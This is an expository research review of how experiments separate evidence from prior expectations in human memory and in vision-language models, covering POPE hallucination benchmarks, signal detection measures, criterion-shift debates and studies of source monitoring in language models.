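Many comparisons set new results from models beside older results from people, who were given different materials and instructions. Šardi and Repovš (2025), in their thesis proposal *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, plan to test both people and models. Their task is inspired by the DRM word lists but uses ambiguous or misleading cues to test long-term memory and the ability to check what comes to mind. They would measure people's accuracy, reaction times and mental effort, and give models parallel tasks with specially written prompts. They expect models to confabulate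 more when prompts are vague or ambiguous, but they have no results yet.

The two versions of the task would have to be equally demanding, and reaction time has no obvious counterpart in a model. Because a model's long-term knowledge is in its weights, a task that supplies no evidence in the context would test false beliefs about the world as well as false reports of something the model was shown.

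Scoring the answers is difficult too. For a related project at the University of Ljubljana, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, in *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, collected 608 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to prompts designed to provoke confabulation. Three cognitive science students annotated the answers, and 359 (59%) were counted as confabulations. Agreement between individual annotators was only moderate, at 0.605 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The definition covers any unsupported or misleading content that the model presents as fact, so it includes errors unrelated to what is typical. The students did not do the task themselves, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 59%.

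## Which experiments separate evidence from prior?

The Ljubljana annotators could judge whether an answer from Llama was false, but not whether different evidence would have changed it. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same question under different conditions. They can remove the evidence, reverse it, gradually degrade it, or vary how typical the lures are.

### Removing the evidence

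Removing the evidence shows what a person or model would report from the prior alone. Steyvers and Hemmer did this by asking people to name kitchen objects without seeing a kitchen, and Asadi and colleagues by asking models questions about missing images. If a report disappears when the evidence is removed, the evidence contributed to it.

A conclusion is harder to draw when removing the evidence leaves the report unchanged. Suppose a model says there is a fridge in a photograph of a kitchen, and says the same when it gets no photograph. The prior was enough to produce the answer, but the model may still have detected the fridge when it had the photograph.

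Removing the whole picture can also hide the influence of the prior. A blank picture removes both the fridge and the kitchen that would lead a model to expect one. A model that named Kennedy because of the rest of the scene would probably not name him from a blank picture, even though the face made no difference to its original answer.

*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) added enough noise to pictures to remove most of the visual information. It attributed 80% of falsely reported objects to something misleading in the image and only 8.6% mainly to the language prior. In one example, a model reported a television while attending mostly to a microwave with a similar glass panel. But the noise also hid the surrounding scene, so the 8.6% leaves out any object that the model expected because of that scene. Covering only a fridge, for example, and leaving the rest of the kitchen visible would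 be a better test.

Researchers also have to choose whether to put anything in place of the evidence. Most send the question alone, but Chen and colleagues used a blank image because the detection methods they were testing need an image. A model can correctly report that a blank image is blank, so the two procedures may give different results.

### Reversing the evidence

In a counterfactual image, such as a dog with five legs, the prior and the evidence predict different answers, so the type of error is informative. "Four" follows the prior, while "six" is probably a miscount. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so it can't distinguish these errors.

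*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) applied the method to visual illusions. In a typical illusion, two equal lines look unequal, and making their lengths really differ breaks the illusion. The models usually answered that the illusion held in both original and altered images. They did this on multiple-choice questions too, so a preference for the word "yes" cannot fully explain it. The paper suggests that the training data contained too few broken illusions, which is plausible, but the paper did not test it.

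Some tests combine reversal with removal. *ESC* (2026) describes HallusionBench, a set of 1,129 questions that includes questions with no image, with an original image and with an edited one. If a model gives the same answer in all three cases even though the edit should have changed it, that answer is prior-driven by the definition used here.

The main weakness of reversal is that the altered detail may be hard to see. Researchers therefore need to check separately that the model can perceive it, as Bao and colleagues did by showing the replaced faces alone. Reversal also creates a conflict that is rare in ordinary pictures. Like the office without books, it shows what happens when that conflict arises but not how often it does.

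### Grading the lures

If errors come from expectations, people and models should accept typical lures more often than atypical ones. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a test on this idea and called it POPE, for "polling-based object probing evaluation". They took 500 everyday photographs and asked six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the objects were present and three were absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

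- **Random:** any objects missing from the photograph.
- **Popular:** the missing objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Co-occurring:** the missing objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph. Li and colleagues call these "adversarial".

The table gives false alarm rates calculated from their accuracy figures for three of the five models.

| Model | Hits | False alarms: random | Popular | Co-occurring |
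|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 93–94% | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 82–83% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| LLaVA | over 99% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

InstructBLIP accepted nearly three times as many co-occurring lures as random ones. Neither careless guessing nor a general preference for "yes" would produce that pattern. LLaVA answered "yes" to almost everything, so its results provide little evidence about expectations.

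Graded lures still do not show where the error arises. A model might accept "fork" because forks usually appear beside plates, or because a knife in the picture looks like a fork. An object that usually appears with the others is also more likely to be in the picture but missing from its labels.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Fewer of the "no" labels were wrong, at 0.3% for random lures, 2.6% for popular ones and 2.2% for co-occurring ones. Correcting the labels almost doubled the number of false alarms on the random version for most models. Some objects labelled as present were absent, such as a "motorcycle" that was really a scooter, so a model's "yes" to them now counted as a false alarm. Models made so few errors with random lures that label errors affected the results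 as much as the models' own errors did.

By 2025, many open-weight models answered more than 90% of POPE's questions correctly for both present and absent objects, even when scored against corrected labels. POPE is still used regularly. *Beyond Logits*, from November 2026, tested a method for reducing hallucination on more than 20,000 POPE questions from three collections of images. *Mask What Matters* (2026) used the corrected labels, but only for one of its three collections. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), researchers usually report POPE alongside other measures because none has become the standard. POPE can still identify a model with a serious problem, but it does little to separate good models. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding a test with harder lures.

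### Making the evidence worse

An experimenter can also keep the question the same and blur the picture, show it for less time, or make a page fainter. On the Bayesian account, the influence of the prior should grow steadily as the evidence gets worse. This method can show how quickly that influence grows, while removing the evidence entirely shows only the end point.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses a similar method to study when language models decide to act. It scores each question by the strength of the evidence and plots how often the model answers "yes" at each score. A steep curve means the model distinguishes strong evidence from weak. The point where the curve crosses from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" shows how much evidence the model requires. An experimenter could plot separate curves for typical and atypical objects to see whether the model needs less evidence for a telephone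 than for a skull.

False alarms are evidence of the prior's influence only if they rise more for typical lures than for atypical ones. Degrading the evidence equally for people and models is difficult, because a blur that hides a cup from a person may leave enough information for a model to recognize it.

Schmidt (2013), in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, argues that researchers studying unconscious perception should vary the visibility of a picture directly, rather than show everyone the same picture and select the trials on which people say they saw nothing. A person who answers "not seen" may have had some evidence, but less than they require before saying "seen", so the selected trials depend on how cautious the person is.

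### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory* distinguishes between how well someone tells present items from absent ones and how readily they say "present". It assumes that every item produces some amount of evidence, which could be a feeling of familiarity in a person or a difference between two probabilities in a model. Absent items usually produce less evidence than present ones. In the simplest version, the amounts for present and absent items follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The person or model answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

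If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher proportions and negative for lower ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who cannot tell present from absent. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is negative for someone who tends to say "present" and positive for someone who tends to say "absent".

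Suppose people in an office experiment give these results:

| Objects | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Atypical | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |

For typical objects, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so

d′ = 1.645 + 0.253 ≈ 1.90

c = −½ (1.645 − 0.253) ≈ −0.70

Sensitivity is about 0.4 lower for typical objects, even though their higher hit rate alone would suggest better memory. The difference in the response criterion, c, is much larger, about 1.2, and means that people say "present" far more readily when an object belongs in an office. This readiness produces both the extra hits and the extra false alarms.

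The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asked models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal, used a standard correction that calculates the rate for x "yes" answers out of n as (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). With this correction, a perfect score on 24 studied words and eight lures, the numbers in Cao and colleagues' test of GPT-4.1, would give a d′ of about 3.6, the highest possible on that test.

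Signal detection can change which model looks best. POPE's main score, F1, combines the share of present objects a model accepts with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had the lowest F1 of 17 models but the highest d′, 3.66, because it accepted 99.8% of present objects and 20.6% of absent ones. Ovis2-4B had the highest F1 and a d′ of 3.27. InternVL's d′ is uncertain because it depends on about three missed objects, but the model's low F1 rank seems to reflect a lenient criterion rather than poor perception.

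POPE cannot show whether typicality affects sensitivity or the criterion, because all three versions use the same present objects. InstructBLIP's sensitivity (d′) falls from about 2.5 with random lures to 1.6 with co-occurring ones, and its criterion (c) falls from −0.3 to −0.7, almost entirely because false alarms increase. A proper test needs both typical and atypical objects, with some of each present and some absent.

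### A lower criterion or a more familiar lure?

Even a complete set of hits and false alarms does not settle why people falsely recognize a word. Michael Miller and George Wolford argued in 1999 that much false recognition on DRM lists is a criterion shift, in which people notice that "sleep" fits a list about beds and therefore accept it on less evidence. Miller and Wolford included the critical words on some lists to measure hits as well as false alarms, and found a much more lenient criterion (c) for these words than for others.

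John Wixted and Vincent Stretch replied in 2000 that the same results would appear if people used one criterion throughout and the related words had made "sleep" more familiar. They also doubted that people change their criterion from one test word to the next.

The office example shows why the two explanations are so hard to separate. Put the average evidence for atypical lures at 0 and measure everything else from there:

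| | Criterion shift | More familiar lure |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical objects, absent | 0 | 0 |
| Atypical objects, present | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Typical objects, absent | 0 | 1.39 |
| Typical objects, present | 1.90 | 3.29 |
| Criterion for atypical objects | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Criterion for typical objects | 0.25 | 1.64 |

Both columns produce the same four rates. In both, c is negative for typical objects, because the formula measures the cut-off from the midpoint between present and absent objects of the same kind. If present and absent objects both move up and the cut-off stays where it was, c falls just as it would if the person had become more lenient. A difference in c therefore doesn't prove that anyone changed their cut-off.

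*Forced choice* prevents participants from saying "yes" to everything. They see two objects and have to pick the one that was in the room. If both are typical, a tendency to say "yes" to typical objects favours neither. With equal-width bell curves, the share of correct choices should be Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns a distance back into a proportion. That is 91% for typical pairs and 95% for atypical ones. If people do equally well on both kinds of pair, the difference in d′ was probably an artefact of the yes-or-no test.

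To settle the dispute, an experimenter can pair a typical lure with an atypical one, so that neither choice is right. People should choose the typical lure 84% of the time if typical lures really seem more familiar, but 50% of the time if only the criterion differs and people choose on the evidence alone. Pairs of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, because any extra familiarity would affect both typical objects equally.

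But people might also pick the typical lure because they reason that it was more likely to be there. The experimenter can weaken that reason by telling them, truthfully, that typical objects are the right answer no more often than atypical ones. If they still preferred the typical lure, that would favour Wixted and Stretch's explanation, but only to the extent that they believed the instruction.

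A similar dispute has begun over vision models. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined false "yes" answers about the colour, state and material of objects. For colour, the image usually pushed the model towards "no", but not far enough. Adjusting the threshold for answering "yes" reduced false alarms by 11 to 17 percentage points in three models, while two methods meant to counteract the prior made no difference. The paper concludes that the threshold was misplaced and the prior was not dominant. For materials, false alarms were common even for words the model had almost no prior tendency to accept. Some of what looks like reliance on the prior may therefore be a general tendency to say "yes".

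### Does signal detection fit language models?

Signal detection is useful only if sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are separate. Something that makes a model more willing to give one answer should change c but not d′. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) tested this with six open-weight models, each before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI.

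Laubrock changed the order of the two possible answers and also told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by AI. He calculated d′ from the probabilities each model gave to "AI" and "human" rather than from counts of its answers, so he could measure d′ even when a model always gave the same answer.

Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. On average, c changed by 1.19 and sensitivity (d′) by 0.14. Reversing the answer order changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but they were statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 base-rate comparisons. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, and sensitivity moved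 reliably in three of them.

The theory therefore fits fairly well but not perfectly. A small difference in d′ between two prompts could come from the prompts alone. The results also mean that a model has no single criterion. Before further training, OLMo 2 called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the answer options in one order and none with them in the other.

The study also shows how much weight models give to a stated prior. If a model followed Bayes' rule and took the stated share as its prior, raising it from 20% to 80% would shift the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

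ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

Before the further training, the models shifted by only 6% to 51% of the amount they should have. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The size of the shift depended on the prompt's wording. For one Gemma model, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the human share first.

These judgements were poor to begin with, and d′ was often close to zero or negative. A negative d′ means that the model labelled human texts as AI-written more often than it did AI texts, which a change of criterion cannot explain. A share stated in the prompt may also work differently from a prior in the weights, such as the expectation that offices have telephones.

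### How willing are models to answer?

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) list an overly lenient threshold for asserting something among the possible causes of a wrong answer. Published figures suggest that leading models differ enormously in this respect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline. Its "hallucination rate" is

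wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. At their maximum effort settings, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

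Only one model answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so it does not lack knowledge, but it seldom declines to answer. Comparing two such models on false reports alone would confuse willingness to answer with reliance on the prior. However, the rate does not measure c, because each model's rate covers only the questions that model could not answer, and these differ between models.

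A model's willingness to guess also depends on the task. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses at facts, but it almost never declined to answer in Han and colleagues' test with missing images. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, declined about half the time in that test. Researchers therefore need to measure the criterion in the same experiment as the errors they want to explain.

### One design for people and models

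A single experiment could combine all four manipulations, starting with photographs of perhaps 200 rooms, each with an empty spot where an object could go. An editor would make four versions of each photograph: one with a typical object, such as a telephone in an office, one with an atypical object of the same size, such as a skull, and two matching versions without the objects. The editor would also retouch the spot in the versions without an object, so that traces of editing do not reveal which versions contain one.

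Before the experiment, separate raters estimate how likely each object is to appear in that kind of room. The models also estimate this without seeing the pictures, since their estimates may differ from people's. The raters also record whether anything else in the room looks like the object.

Each photograph appears at three levels of quality, from clear to badly blurred. The researchers choose the levels separately for people and for each model, using objects that are neither typical nor atypical, so that d′ is about 3, 2 and 1. This makes the evidence about equally useful to people and models. Combining two levels of typicality, object present or absent, and three levels of quality gives 12 conditions. In a further condition, participants get only the name of the room.

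Every question has the form "Is there a telephone in this picture?", with a confidence rating from 1 to 6. Each person sees each room only once, and a model gets each question in a new session. The order of the answers varies. One group of people answers with the picture in view, as a model does, and another answers from memory after a delay. Half of the participants and half of the model sessions also receive the true information that each kind of object is present half the time. A forced-choice test follows. Using many rooms matters more than repeating questions.

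The Bayesian account makes exact predictions for this design. For the fewest errors, the criterion should be

c = −ln(prior odds) / d′

where the prior odds are the probability that the object is present divided by the probability that it is absent. If participants expect typical objects 90% of the time and atypical ones 10% of the time, the odds are 9 and 1/9. The predicted rates of saying "yes" are then:

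| Quality of the picture | Typical, present | Typical, absent | Atypical, present | Atypical, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (d′ = 3) | 99% | 22% | 78% | 1% |
| Blurred (d′ = 2) | 98% | 54% | 46% | 2% |
| Badly blurred (d′ = 1) | over 99% | 96% | 4% | under 1% |

As the picture gets worse, the answers come to depend almost entirely on whether the object is typical. If someone believes that typical and atypical objects are each present half the time, the prior odds are 1 for both, so c should be 0 and the answers should no longer differ between the two kinds.

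Other explanations predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| Only the evidence matters | Typical and atypical lures draw equal numbers of false alarms, and both numbers rise as the picture gets worse |
| Only the prior matters | Answers are the same whether the object is present or absent, so d′ is near 0 even for clear pictures |
| Prior and evidence combine by Bayes' rule | The difference in c grows as the picture gets worse and disappears for those who believe the true base rate; d′ is the same for both kinds of object |
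| Typical lures seem more familiar | The difference in false alarms remains after participants learn the base rate, and they prefer typical lures to atypical ones in forced choice |
| Typical objects are encoded less well | d′ is lower for typical objects in both the yes-or-no test and forced choice between objects of the same kind |
| Misperception | False alarms occur mainly where something in the room resembles the lure, whether or not the lure is typical |
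| General readiness to say "yes" | c is equally low for typical and atypical objects |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, a model might have a low c for everything and an even lower one for telephones. The two groups of people also make the comparison with models more informative. If people falsely report telephones only after a delay, while a model does so with a clear picture still in its context, fading memory may explain the people's errors but cannot explain the model's.

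## Can a model tell where its report came from?

A tester can find out whether a report depends on the evidence by changing the evidence. The person who makes the report usually can't do this and has to judge from the memory itself. Someone who thinks there was a telephone in the office may have seen it, imagined it, or seen one in a different office. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for judging where a memory came from. An encyclopedia entry, *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it.

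A model that could judge whether a statement came from its context or its weights could warn users when it was guessing.

### How people judge where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard theory of how people judge where a memory came from. In this theory, a memory does not normally include a label for its source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. Memories of things people saw tend to have more detail about sensations, place and time, while memories of things they imagined tend to include more traces of the thinking that produced them. A visitor who remembers the telephone's colour and its place on the desk will probably conclude that they saw it. People usually make these judgements quickly, but they can also reason about them, for example by recalling that they never looked at the desk.

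*Reality monitoring* is the special case of telling what one perceived from what one imagined. It should be especially difficult for typical objects. An office brings a telephone to mind so easily that imagining one leaves little trace of effort, and a visitor could later mistake the thought for something they saw. People can also reason that they probably saw a telephone because they expect offices to have one.

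### Remembering a source or guessing it

Suppose people study a list of objects, each paired with either a kitchen or a bathroom. Later they see the word "toothbrush" and answer "kitchen", "bathroom" or "new". If the toothbrush was paired with the bathroom, a person could answer correctly by remembering the pairing or by guessing from where toothbrushes are usually kept. The share of correct answers therefore reflects both memory and guessing, as *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* points out.

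Psychologists separate the two with a *multinomial processing tree*. This is a diagram of the mental steps that could lead to each answer, with a probability for each step. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, a study of people's memory for cheaters and cooperators in a game, uses a version with four probabilities. Applied to the objects, they are:

- **D:** the person recognises the object as one they studied.
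- **d:** having recognised it, they also remember its source.
- **b:** having failed to recognise it, they guess that they studied it.
- **g:** having no memory of the source, they guess the expected room.

For an object in its expected room, the person can remember the source, recognise the object and guess the room, or guess both. The probability of a correct source answer is therefore

P(correct | expected room) = Dd + D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

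For an object in the unexpected room, a correct guess has to go against expectation, so g becomes 1 − g:

P(correct | unexpected room) = Dd + D(1 − d)(1 − g) + (1 − D)b(1 − g)

If D is 0.7, d is 0.4, b is 0.3 and g is 0.8, people will give the correct room for 69% of objects in expected rooms and 38% of those in unexpected rooms. They remember the two kinds of source equally well, so the whole difference comes from guessing.

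Researchers estimate g partly from objects that were never on the list. If someone wrongly accepts "hairbrush" and assigns it to the bathroom, they must have guessed the room, because there was no source to remember.

Ute Bayen and colleagues applied this method to schemas in 2000. In two experiments, two sources each presented some information that people would expect from that source and some they would sooner expect from the other. A doctor and a lawyer would be one such pair. Participants identified the source better when it was the expected one, but according to the model, this advantage came from guessing the expected source when they did not remember the actual one. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* (2023) cites this as evidence that schemas affect guessing more than memory for the source. It adds that people adjust their guesses to the experiment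 itself. If they notice that most bathroom objects came with the kitchen, they guess the kitchen for bathroom objects whose source they don't remember.

In both formulas, guessing matters less as d rises. This fits *Stereotypes as Source-Monitoring Cues*, which found that people misattributed stereotypical behaviour to a person only when the original source was hard to identify and their recollection was impaired.

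Some experiments have found that people remember unexpected sources better than expected ones. Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, note that people predict the opposite. For example, they expect to remember the location of a toothbrush in a bathroom better than that of shampoo in a kitchen. In two experiments with about 120 people each, Schaper and Bayen explained this mistake to half of the participants in a detailed recording before they studied the objects. This reduced the mistake but did not eliminate it. People's predictions of how well they will remember a source are therefore unreliable, even when they know about the problem.

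### A toaster in the bathroom

With only two possible rooms, someone who wrongly places an object in its usual room might be relying on knowledge or choosing at random. A third room makes it possible to tell these apart. In *Where was the toaster?*, Zöllner, Klein and colleagues (2022) had 51 people explore a virtual flat on a computer screen and carry out tasks with household objects. The flat had a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, and only some objects were in their usual rooms. The researchers tested participants' memory a day later and again after a week.

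If the toaster was in the bathroom, answering "bathroom" suggests memory, "kitchen" suggests construction from general knowledge, and "bedroom" suggests a plain guess. When participants got the room of a misplaced object wrong, they chose its usual room more often than the unrelated one. They did this more for objects they had not needed for a task, which they presumably remembered less well. After a week, they also tended to remember their uses of objects from the same kind of room as closer together in time than their uses of objects from different kinds of room.

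Participants did better overall with objects in their usual rooms, where general knowledge also gives the right answer. Some of the correct answers about misplaced objects will have been lucky guesses, and answers naming the unrelated room let us estimate how many. For example, people might answer "bathroom" 60% of the time, "kitchen" 30% and "bedroom" 10%. If random guesses fall equally on all three rooms, they account for 10 percentage points of each answer. That leaves about 50% for memory ("bathroom") and 20% for general knowledge ("kitchen").

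### Words supplied and words invented

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a reality-monitoring test for six open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. The test used pairs of related words from DRM lists. For half of the pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For the rest, it received one word and a blank to fill in with a word of its own. The model then had to classify the second word as "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

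When the question came straight away, all six models correctly classified all of their own words, but a model that always answered "internal" would get the same score. Accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 70B classified 94.4% correctly when it did every step in one reply, and 100% when the steps came in separate messages. Gemma 3 12B classified only 47.9% correctly with separate messages.

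Some errors began before the source question, when the model misread the supplied word. Gemma 3 12B failed to copy 63.2% of the supplied words in the one-reply version. The right answer is then unclear, because if the user supplies "pillow" and the model writes "blanket", the word in the reply is the model's own, but the researchers would score "internal" as wrong. Gemma correctly classified all 53 words it had copied accurately.

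However, misreading does not explain the model's poor result with separate messages. It misread only 10.4% of the words in that case, but correctly classified 69 of the 129 it had copied accurately, little better than chance. These figures also imply that it classified all 15 misread words as its own, which is arguably correct.

### The same test after a delay

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any source questions. Each question gave the first word of a pair and asked whether the second had been supplied. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after every trial. The table shows average accuracy across 4,800 runs, with chance accuracy at 50%.

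| | Supplied words | Model's own words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models now did much better on supplied words than on their own. Ranjan and colleagues think Johnson's theory predicts this, because perceived items should have richer detail to identify them after a delay. But most of the models had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0, so the apparent advantage for supplied words was mostly a tendency to answer "external". One Gemma model misclassified all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. People doing this kind of task also tend to mistake their own words for supplied ones, but their accuracy is well above chance. Only Llama 3.3 70B did clearly better than chance without feedback, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

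Feedback removed the bias but left average accuracy almost unchanged, although it affected different models in opposite ways. After 10 pairs, Llama's d′ rose to 2.3 with feedback, while Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95. Gemma was using information about the source, but it tended to reverse the labels, classifying supplied words as its own and its own words as supplied. The poor results with feedback are surprising because the feedback on each pair also named the type of pair the model had just completed, so the conversation contained the information needed for the test.

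Feedback also made models misread more of the supplied words, multiplying the odds of a misreading by 3.7 in the shorter runs. But the models did poorly even on words they had read correctly. Without feedback, they correctly classified 79.1% of those and 67.9% of the words they had misread. With feedback, they did slightly better on the misread words.

To answer correctly after the delay, a model has to find the earlier message and check whether it contained a blank. Finding the word is not enough, because the model wrote it in its own reply in both cases. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum context length at the default setting of the software that ran the models. If a conversation exceeded that length, the software may have dropped its oldest messages, and the model could then have had to answer without the message it was asked about. Repeating the experiment with a longer limit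 would settle this.

The researchers suggest that performance depends on how many parameters a model uses at once rather than how many it has in total. Llama 4, the largest of the six, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token and did no better than some much smaller models. This is still a guess, because the researchers tested only six models and only one clearly succeeded. All six are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may do much better.

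### Confidence that does not track accuracy

When the source question came immediately, models tended to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. After the delay, this difference disappeared, with average confidence in correct and wrong answers within the same run differing by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence was 0.06 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Confidence depended far more on the model than on whether the answer was right.

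The clearest case is Llama 3.3 70B, the model that was best at identifying sources. Ranjan and colleagues measured its confidence with the *AUC* (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. With feedback after 10 pairs, Llama's AUC was 0.34, so its wrong answers usually had the higher ratings. This was partly because its confidence differed between supplied words and its own. Among supplied words alone, feedback strengthened the link between confidence and accuracy, but a user who saw only the overall ratings would still have been misled.

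A perfect score on this test would not show whether a model can tell where its words came from without a record in the conversation. The test conversation shows every blank, so a model can classify its own words by reading carefully. But if a model falsely reports a telephone in a photograph, nothing in the conversation marks the telephone as the model's addition. Some researchers therefore look for signs of a report's source in the model's internal activity.

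### Internal states with and without a document

Many AI systems search for relevant documents and add them to the context before the model answers. If the model learned the same document in training, it could answer correctly from its weights, and the answer would look the same as one based on the context. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this by running a model with and without the document and comparing its internal states.

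At each layer, they recorded the list of numbers for the last token before the answer and calculated

sₗ = (hₗᶜ − hₗ⁰) · vₗ

Here hₗᶜ is the list at layer l with the document, hₗ⁰ is the list without it, and vₗ is the direction along which the difference between them varies most across a sample of passages. The calculation gives one number per layer, and a simple classifier uses the numbers from 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues also gave the classifier some measures of how the model's output changed, but these made almost no difference.

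The classifier was tested on nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 250 short Wikipedia passages each. Its AUC, which measures how well it separates passages that were probably in the training data from passages that probably were not, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based only on the probability the model assigned to a passage reached at most 0.60.

Those labels are only a proxy for the source of an answer. A model can read a familiar document from its context, or answer from general knowledge when given an unfamiliar one. Yu and colleagues say that their method cannot establish the source of any individual answer.

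The labels are doubtful even as a record of what was in the training data. The passages labelled as seen came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and those labelled as unseen from after February 2018. But the models date from 2024, and their developers very probably trained them on Wikipedia text from 2018 and later. The classifier may therefore have learned to distinguish older passages from newer ones. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUC by less than 0.06 in the three models tested, so topic is unlikely to be the main explanation. However, matching by topic does not remove differences in date.

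This concern is made more serious by a further test on a collection called MIMIR, where the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, about chance level. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in origin between the seen and unseen passages, but such a difference should normally make the two groups easier to separate. Both groups in MIMIR are Wikipedia text from the same larger collection, so they may lack the difference in date that the classifier relied on elsewhere. Alternatively, the models may have trained on both groups, which would leave nothing to detect.

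Yu and colleagues also used the labels to choose vₗ. This raised the AUC to between 0.97 and 0.98 in three models, but they had also used 100 of the 250 test passages to choose the direction, so the improvement may be smaller on new passages.

### Looking for mirages inside a model

Ben-Levi and colleagues faced a similar labelling problem with their mirage classifiers, or *probes*. They wanted to find cases where a model receives an image but answers as if it had not used it. The answer alone cannot show this, so they compared it with the model's answer to the same question without the image. If the two answers agreed and used similar wording, they labelled the one given with the image mirage-like. If the model declined to answer without the image, they labelled its answer with the image non-mirage-like. They excluded all other cases.

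To stop probes from relying on the topic, they had another model rephrase each question four times. They looked for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question, but different labels. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs (chance is 50%). Some probes used only the internal states from the run with the image, and others used the difference between the states with and without the image. For comparison, a text classifier used only the words of the answer.

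| Questions | Model | States with image | Difference in states | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Ovis2.5-2B | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Radiology | Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Three benchmarks combined | Ovis2.5-2B | 72.2% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
| Three benchmarks combined | Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.2% | 77.4% | 52.2% |

The high accuracy of the difference probes is misleading. The labels depend on whether the model declined to answer without the image, and these probes use its internal states from that same run, including those from when it processed its own answer, so they may be detecting the refusal itself. The probes that used only the states with the image are a fairer test. They did better than the text classifier in all four comparisons, which suggests that the internal states contain some information about the label that the wording of the answer does not. But the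 advantage is only 7 to 13 percentage points, and the data are limited, with 164 training examples for the Ovis probes across all three benchmarks.

The label can also be wrong. Suppose a model guesses that a missing X-ray is normal, then receives the X-ray and correctly reads it as normal. The two answers match, so the second is labelled mirage-like even though the model used the image. A probe might then learn to recognise answers that are easy to guess instead of answers that ignore the image.

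Ben-Levi and colleagues also use the results to argue for two kinds of mirage. Probes worked best on radiology questions, and about 98% of the mirage-like answers there were to questions that seemed to require the image. On the other benchmarks, the figure was only 50% to 58%. To measure how much a model could learn from the question alone, they calculated

PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

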